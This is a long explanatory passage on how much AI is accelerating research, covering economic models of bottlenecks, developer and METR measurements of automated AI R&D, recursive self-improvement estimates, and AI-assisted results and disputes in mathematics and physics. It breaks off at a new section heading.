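Jacky Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, starts from people's time rather than a laboratory's money. Liang treats a job as a series of E decisions. For most of them the AI can guess what the person wants, but a fraction ν (nu) are novel, and there the person has to spell it out. The person also checks the output, corrects mistakes and splits the job into pieces the AI can handle. If each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, total human effort is

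H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where H now stands for effort and the three *c*'s are the costs of checking, correcting and splitting up.

Better AI makes the sum in brackets smaller. But a job twice as large still takes twice the human effort, unless all four terms reach zero and the AI can do the job alone. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper's simulations illustrate the model without testing it. The assumptions are that decisions are independent, that each is either novel or routine, that checking means inspecting the output, that people know what they want from the start, and that the AI does not learn during the job. Some of these clearly fail in certain cases. For example, a computer can check a formal proof without anyone reading it. Elsewhere, frequent checking looks hard to avoid, since an AI that gets each step right 99%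 of the time will complete 100 steps in a row without error only about 37% of the time.

Liang applies Amdahl's law to science. If roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a chain of insights that each depend on the last, research can speed up at most tenfold (1/0.1). Liang notes that this fits Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in five to ten years.

The match between Liang's estimate and Amodei's forecast is weak evidence for either. Liang gives no source for the 10% share of slow steps. A 5% share would raise the limit to a 20-fold speed-up and a 20% share would lower it to 5-fold, and Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years covers that whole range. The tenfold limit also assumes that routine work takes no time. If routine work instead becomes ten times faster, which Liang calls plausible, the total speed-up is only 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about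 5.3.

Another problem is that the 10% in Liang's model, ν, is the share of decisions that need a person, whereas Amdahl's law uses the share of work that has to happen in sequence. Choosing a research question may need human judgement, but a thousand laboratories can do it at the same time. A routine test may need no judgement and still have to wait for the result of the previous one. Liang's routine work includes running assays and screening compounds, and how long these take depends partly on biology. Liang acknowledges that the model leaves out such physical delays, so for laboratory science the share that stays slow could easily be more than 10%.

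The share of research that stays slow could also be far below 10%, because work that can't be split up may still go faster. Liang concedes that an AI thinking a hundred times as fast as a person could fit a year of consecutive insights into a few days. The tenfold limit on the speedup holds only if people, or something equally slow, supply the insights. Liang also expects the slow share, ν, to shrink as novel decisions become routine. The 10% figure is best treated as an illustration of Amdahl's law.

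### Can AI remove the slow steps?

The calculations so far mostly assume that the list of tasks stays fixed while the AI improves. The main objection is that a capable AI would change the list. Amodei's example was a cell-culture test that replaces a slow animal experiment. Researchers could also simulate a process instead of running it, or design an experiment that needs one round instead of five.

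Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) use the term "inventions in the method of invention" for innovations that make research and development more efficient by improving observation, analysis, communication or organisation. They argue that these inventions have long-lasting effects on growth, whereas some other innovations raise productivity growth only until everybody who wants them has them.

In Jones's model, the reply means that ρ keeps falling. With θ = −1, each halving of the human share multiplies the limit by four. If an AI starts by taking over a quarter of human tasks, the limit is 4. It rises to 16 when the remaining human share halves, and to 64 when it halves again. A bottleneck that looks severe today might therefore matter little in fifteen years. θ could also change, because a laboratory has to work with its existing methods over a month but can replace most of them over a decade.

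An audience member asked Jones whether AI might help overcome bottlenecks in ways earlier technologies could not, and he said yes. He added that everything is a bottleneck until people get very good at it, and then something else becomes the bottleneck. He expected the biggest effects in work already done entirely on a computer, such as designing algorithms.

*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes and examines the claim that once AI can automate AI research, the automated engineers will solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything". Even for AI software, which should be among the most favourable cases, advocates of rapid acceleration give limited odds. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden) estimates a chance of about 60% that AI working on its own software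 would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

Removing a slow step takes research, which is often slow too. Before researchers can rely on a cell-culture test instead of an animal experiment, they have to show that the two agree, which means running many of the animal experiments. Every later project then benefits, so fields that repeat the same slow step thousands of times should gain more than fields where each experiment is different.

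Jones describes a history in which new research tools moved bottlenecks but rarely removed them. AI could break that pattern because a general-purpose system could be applied to whichever step is holding research up, whereas a telescope improved only observation. 2.25 or 4 therefore shouldn't be treated as a permanent ceiling on the speedup. But a five- or ten-year forecast needs an estimate of how fast the slow steps would go, and this argument doesn't include one.

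### When ideas get harder to find

Jones's multiples describe the moment just after the AI arrives. What happens later depends on φ. If φ is below zero, each advance makes the next one harder, perhaps because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

Suppose φ = −1 and an outcome Z is at 100, rising by 1 a year. If AI makes research ten times as productive, Z rises by 10 a year at first. After 15 years Z reaches 200, where each further gain takes twice as much research as it did at 100, so Z rises by only 5 a year. Without AI, Z would have reached 114 by then and would be rising by about 0.9 a year. The ratio between the two rates in the same year has therefore fallen from 10 to less than 6.

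The speedup has not fallen when measured in calendar time. Without AI, Z would have needed 150 years to reach 200, ten times the 15 years it took with AI, because researchers would have met the same difficulties. Forecasts of "decades in years" are about calendar time, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas weakens them less than one might expect.

For outcomes measured by percentage growth, such as income per person or the power of computer chips, Jones notes that the effect fades whenever φ is below 1. He cites work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors suggesting that φ is below 1 in both cases.

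The calendar comparison also assumes that research effort would stay constant without AI. But the number of researchers has been growing by a few per cent a year, and some of the progress expected over the next 50 years depends on that growth continuing. If effort grows by 4% a year with or without AI, a single tenfold jump in research productivity fits 50 years of progress into about 12 years, rather than 5. To shorten that further, the AI would have to keep improving after it arrives, or keep taking over tasks that people still do.

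## How much of a researcher's work can AI do now?

The share of research tasks that machines can do matters most in Jones's model, but nobody has measured it for science as a whole. The nearest figures come from companies that use their current AI systems to build the next ones. AI development is a favourable case because its researchers work almost entirely on computers, so the companies have records of most of what they do and can often judge a change to a model by its test scores. The developers also produced most of these figures themselves, about products they sell.

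### What developers report

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) its Claude models do. The index uses Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

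AL4 roughly matches the second meaning of "human-level research", completing a project that somebody else has chosen, except that a person still supervises. It differs slightly from Jones's automation share, which also depends on cost. The rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude improved. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all to AL4 within a few months.

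Claude also did much of the measuring. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July, Anthropic sampled 20% of its activity each week and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic admits the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Despite Hall's point that new tools create new tasks for people, a comparison with the tasks of January 2026 did not show people taking on more work of entirely new kinds. Half a year is a short time for such work to appear, however.

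An older measure is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, that share rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But people still review the code, and review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

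OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention, a figure that excludes failed tasks. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

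### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known independent measure is the "50% time horizon" from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR paid programmers to do many of the tasks and timed them, according to Understanding AI. One task, making a program for testing financial trades run faster on graphics chips, took people about eight hours. The time horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, to about three hours for GPT-5, from 2025.

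METR also publishes a stricter 80% horizon, which can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The measure no longer works well for the best models. Testers need many tasks that a model fails to find the length at which it fails half the time, and METR has too few tasks that are long enough. In spring 2026, METR estimated that length as "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Newer models could be slightly better or ten times better, and the existing tasks would hardly show the difference. Longer tasks are expensive to build, because timing a two-week task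 means paying a specialist, and preferably several, for two weeks.

Forecasts of AI's 50% time horizon are fragile because they depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three since 2024. Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend to suggest, tentatively, that AI will complete R&D projects of several months by mid-2028. If the horizon starts from 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every seven months, it would reach about 230 hours by July 2028, or six weeks of full-time work. If it doubles every three months, it would reach about 8,200 hours, or four years. Both figures are for tasks with a clear specification and a way to score the result, which many research projects lack.

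### Can an agent do a whole project?

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers, who knew the questions better than any outside reviewer, rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be hard on work that competes with their own. The cases are still informative, because a test that checked only whether the code worked would have counted both projects as successes.

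The AI Scientist, a research agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. The version that did this, AI Scientist-v2, worked without human-written templates, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026. Chan and colleagues, including Jeff Clune, who also worked on the system, call it an early proof of concept and caution that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

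Workshop reviewers mostly judge from the text whether a paper is sound and interesting, and they rarely repeat the experiments. The AI Scientist's success therefore shows that an agent can carry out all the steps and produce something that passes as modest research, but not that the finding was correct or useful. Stanford HAI also reports that few AI discoveries have been confirmed by experiment so far.

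Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at judgement within a project. Anthropic compared models' choices of the next step in research sessions with the choices people had made. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to the news-summary site gentic.news. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project, because the aim and the results so far rule out most options. But choosing good next steps is a large part of what a research supervisor does.

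### Has AI research become faster?

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that, in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the report. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup of more than 2 times plausible.

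METR then spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining the question with access to Anthropic's internal data. The team looked at test scores for released and unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

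The estimates of this speed-up measure different things:

| What became faster | Who estimated it | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research, compared with doing it without AI | Anthropic, public report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| Growth of Anthropic's test scores | Anthropic, documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| The same, with newer unreleased models added | METR, November 2026 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
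| Growth of test scores with other developers' models included | METR, November 2026 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, all evidence considered | METR, November 2026 | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Employees' own work with the newest internal model | Anthropic staff, informal polls, October 2026 | About 12 |

Most of the test-score figures are based on an index that combines many tests into one number. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis.

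AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index of AI capability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. AI was doing little of the work in AI laboratories at the time. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline begins at about the same date, so the later doubling would come on top of this earlier jump. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the doubling. It very tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

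Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to take out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised a report with the company's own analysis in the following weeks. METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies have given it access to their models. It also judged that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That makes the assessment better evidence than the company's own figures, though readers still have to trust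 METR's reading of the unpublished data.

Anthropic's August finding of no doubling is probably out of date for progress on well-specified tasks. It is unclear whether the new pace will last, because the evidence covers only about one year at one company.

The employees' figure of 12 and an overall factor of 2 could both be right, though they look inconsistent. If AI made the steps it helps with 12 times as fast and left the others unchanged, Amdahl's law gives an overall doubling in speed when the assisted steps originally took about 55% of the time. However, the poll is poor evidence because, as METR pointed out, staff had answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and framing, among other things.

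No one knows how to convert individual productivity gains into overall progress. When a poll put the typical gain at about fourfold, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strongly disagreed and guessed that about fivefold would be enough, if it meant that staff did their work that much faster. Redwood's guess implies that the speed of people's work limits progress a good deal, while Anthropic's estimate implies that the main limits are computing power and training time.

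### When AI improves AI

Unlike most research, AI research creates a product that can do more of the research. Chan and colleagues ask whether this could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because a developer can use a better model almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture.

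In this loop, better AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. At that rate, AI could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that each would do research as well as a top human expert.

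More researchers help only if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the total research effort. The authors write the improvement in *A* over time as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ,

where λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps and β (beta) how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

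Historical data from three areas of AI research give average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At these values, each doubling of *A* takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and the loop would slow down.

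The evidence does not clearly exclude the second case. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1, in one of them to 0.38. The historical estimates also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including those would raise *r*.

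Three other things could slow the loop even if *r* is above 1:

- Experiments on AI need computing power. If they need proportionally more as models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.
- Training needs data. AI can generate its own for mathematics and programming, where a computer checks the answer, but perhaps not for other subjects.
- A training run can last three months or more. It works like the 12 months of follow-up in the Casgevy trial, since a larger workforce cannot shorten it directly, though researchers can improve an existing model in the meantime.

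AI leading 26% of the work is also far from full automation. While people still do some of the tasks, a better model raises total research effort less than proportionally. If a 10% improvement in software raises effort by only 5%, then with the same λ and β the exponent becomes 0.5 × 1.40 − 1.01 = −0.31, and progress gradually slows unless the company adds chips or people. With these values, the loop accelerates by itself only if the 10% improvement raises effort by more than about 7%.

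Tom Cunningham and colleagues (July 2026) use a similar test in *The economics of recursive self-improvement*. They count acceleration as self-sustaining when AI can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues, who cite this work, conclude that the productivity gains had not reached the threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it. METR's finding does not contradict them. It rules out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration, but computing power was still growing, and nobody has seen what would happen if that growth stopped.

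Forecasts of what comes next differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described it as plausible that progress before 2030 would slow down, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle within 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment. Informed people have also guessed too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows this question closely, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

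### Choosing questions, and research outside AI

Most of these measures begin after someone has decided what to work on. METR's tasks come with instructions, and Anthropic's AL4 begins with a person's prompt. Only AL5 requires the AI to identify the problem as well as solve it, and Anthropic found no work at that level. AL5 also requires the AI to deploy the solution with no human involved, which a company might forbid for safety reasons. Claude may therefore be able to choose good questions, but the index can't show this until Claude also does every other step alone.

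How well AI judges results is almost as hard to measure. In Kirgis's two cases, this is where the agents' work failed. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers and rarely replaced them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. If a few decisions account for most of the progress, AI could lead a quarter or even three quarters of the work and still have little part in those decisions.

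AI may be able to do less of the work in other fields. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies that know the work thoroughly and would gain a lot from automating it. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the score went up. In biology, feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive. Chan and colleagues accept that delays outside the computer could hold back even AI systems that are better than any human.

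Some skills should still transfer. Biologists and physicists also write programs, clean data and search the literature, and an agent that can work on AI software for 16 hours can presumably do much of this for them. Jedlička (2026) goes further in *Quo Vadis?*, arguing that if several specialised agents share the work, the scientist's role can shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Anthropic's AL4 describes much the same arrangement.

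## What has AI discovered in mathematics and theory?

Mathematicians and theoretical physicists need no laboratory, so AI should speed up their work more than work in most other fields. In 2026 AI systems solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, although people had posed those problems. In physics, a computer can check only the mathematics, and specialists dispute the largest claim of an AI discovery.

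### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems Erdős posed. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them "open", according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). The label is unreliable because solutions are scattered through decades of journals. That month Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, and Bloom replied that "open" only meant he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

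In January 2026, Erdős problem 728 became the first that mathematicians recognised as solved by AI alone. Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, produced the proof. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem's wording on the Erdős Problems website was vague at the time, so people also had to work out what Erdős had meant. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls it a minor problem that could be solved with known methods. Another problem AI solved that month, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the mathematical olympiad.

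Google DeepMind tried its research agent Aletheia on the same list. AI screened 700 open problems, and human experts then judged the promising answers (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Aletheia found apparently new solutions to four problems, though those problems may not have been especially hard. Its results for nine others were useful literature searches rather than discoveries, because it found solutions that were already published.

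In September, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems a stricter test, using 68 open problems that Bloom picked from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish in a high-level journal. Each system had one attempt at each problem, with a $300 limit and a further 72-hour limit set by Epoch AI, and had to produce a proof that a computer could check. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four systems solved none.

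Adamczewski and Bloom estimate a cost of roughly $10,000 per solved problem, including failed attempts. That estimate rests on only two successes, so Astra's true success rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.5% to about 10%, which puts the cost between about $3,000 and $80,000. *FrontierMath Erdős* also reports that 63 of the 68 problems were still open, so five had been solved, counting attempts outside the official runs. By 29 October, 17 had been solved, though Epoch's count includes solutions by people.

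Costs look much lower when a developer reports only its successes. In August OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten long-standing math problems. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* gave an estimated cost of $2,000 for generating all ten solutions, or $200 each. OpenAI had also tried other major problems and failed, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company had not disclosed how many, or what those attempts cost.

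### What Lean can certify

Adamczewski and Bloom required proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a human or AI writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, a few basic axioms and results already proved.

For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start by defining an even number as twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*. A rule in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of proved results, turns 2*m* + 2*n* into 2(*m* + *n*). That is twice a whole number, so it fits the definition, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof. An author can leave a gap only by marking it with the word "sorry", which anyone can search for.

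This kind of checking suits AI well because the kernel will reject a language model's proof if it has an error on page 90, however convincing the argument sounds. But the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement it is given. If the author had defined "even" as "divisible by 4", the proof would still pass, but the theorem would be about multiples of 4 instead of even numbers.

People therefore have to check the statement, and they also need some assurance about the checker. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask of any such proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

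- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it depend on a bug in the kernel?

A proof can pass all four and still be unoriginal, unimportant or impossible to learn from. When OpenAI released its ten solutions, all with Lean proofs, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still has to judge whether a result matters.

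### Two Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems. One asks, in effect, whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to describe how fluids flow, can break down. OpenAI announced a solution to this problem in September 2026. It had used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

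Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Martin Hairer said that everyone had expected this problem to be solved next, so AI may have brought the solution forward by less than the problem's fame suggests. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November.

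Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some simple ones, all lie on a single line. Their positions determine how far the number of primes differs from mathematicians' estimates. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he steered the search towards particular approaches, while Claude proposed and developed arguments and far surpassed him by the end.

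He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof the next day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and ran other checkers, one of which accepted the proof in just over three minutes. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reported that Sutherland also found that the proof relied on Lean's three standard axioms and did not assume the hypothesis anywhere. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) reported that one widely shared claim of a fatal flaw did not persuade the experts, and that everything had held up as of 2 December.

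The Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was "super excited" by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that nobody fully understands the proof yet (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

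Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, another well-known conjecture in computer science. The conjecture is that computing the permanent of a square grid of numbers takes far more arithmetic than computing its determinant, a similar-looking quantity. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) calls it a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field. Because two companies released proofs on the same day, the recent results are unlikely to depend on a single lucky model.

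### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each group of results. OpenAI says the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt.

Outsiders cannot test that account. Sutherland advised treating the single-prompt claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, which its advisory group had asked for. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI promised to add more (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems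 solved by its unreleased model*). Human readers must check the others, and as of early December, apparently no one had published an independent count of how many are correct.

The release also shows how far a theoretical advance can be from a product. One manuscript gives a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. Standard methods take about *n* log *n* steps for *n* numbers, and the new one raises the log *n* factor to the power 0.9999999999999. For a billion numbers, this lowers the formula's value by about one part in three trillion. The result interests theorists because nobody knew whether *n* log *n* could be beaten.

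Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expects some uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere. If he is right, human understanding becomes the slow step, unless people also leave the applications to AI.

### Physics without a proof checker

In physics, some AI results are modest, and people have checked them closely. Early in 2026, the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger and his colleagues were stuck on a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and he brought it to OpenAI. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper (Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026)). Strominger said they might have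 found the trick on their own the next day, or might never have found it.

*Stringy Corrections from Gravity* (November 2026), a paper on string theory, credits an OpenAI model with most of its core proof strategy. The model left many steps unjustified, and the physicists filled them in.

The largest claim is harder to check. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, and physicists have tried for about a century to combine it with quantum theory. If they treat gravity as small ripples on a fixed background, some calculations give infinite answers. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts without a fixed background. His method has roughly four steps:

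1. Take a region of spacetime bounded by light, namely the light that spreads out from one event and the light that converges on a later one.
2. Solve the equations that gravity must satisfy on that boundary.
3. Turn the quantities that remain free into quantum operators.
4. Join neighbouring regions by adding up all the possible states of the boundary they share.

He reports a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the usual expansion gives an infinite one. He also derives the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies.

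Venkatesa Chandrasekaran works at Stanford and at OpenAI, which supplied the computing. He describes an intensive collaboration with GPT-6 Astra that used about 400 million tokens (Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*). That is about 800 days of work if a researcher's working day equals 500,000 tokens, the rate Chan and colleagues use. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri also thought a paper like this would once have taken years. Chandrasekaran said in a talk about his earlier work that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while agents calculate and explore alternatives (Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026)).

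Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London replied within a day or so. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, accepts that the classical part looks sound but writes that the paper "doesn’t even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". He applies three tests:

- *Does it get a black hole's entropy by counting microscopic states?* Oppenheim says it uses an older indirect argument instead. That argument needs the region to have a finite number of independent states, and he thinks the proof of this assumes what it sets out to show.
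- *Do its predictions stay the same when the coordinates change, as in general relativity?* The paper takes this as an axiom and does not show that any theory satisfies its axioms.
- *Does it reduce to general relativity at large scales?* The argument relies on a Hamiltonian, the operator that governs change over time, which Oppenheim says the paper never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this type of theory. They found 21 and judged that the paper solves one, avoids seven, assumes away six and ignores seven. He did not check every detail of their work, so his own three objections are better evidence than their count. He also defends a rival theory, as Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out, but his objections are specific enough for Chandrasekaran to answer, for example by constructing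 the missing operator. The preprint concedes that it covers gravity without matter, that one step is heuristic, and that it offers nothing currently measurable.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, was harsher. According to Rzeczpospolita, he called the paper worthless and a publicity stunt, and said he had seen thousands of similar claims fail. His quoted comments are about the odds that the paper is right and don't identify an error in it. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he was more positive about a paper by Nathaniel Craig, who proposed a strategy for a long-standing problem in particle theory and had Astra supply much of the rigorous proof.

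A Lean proof would not settle such disputes, because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions describe known physics. OpenAI described another recent manuscript as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objected that its construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that model. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues that even a consistent theory may describe some other universe, and that only observation can decide.

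### Thomas Wolf's objection

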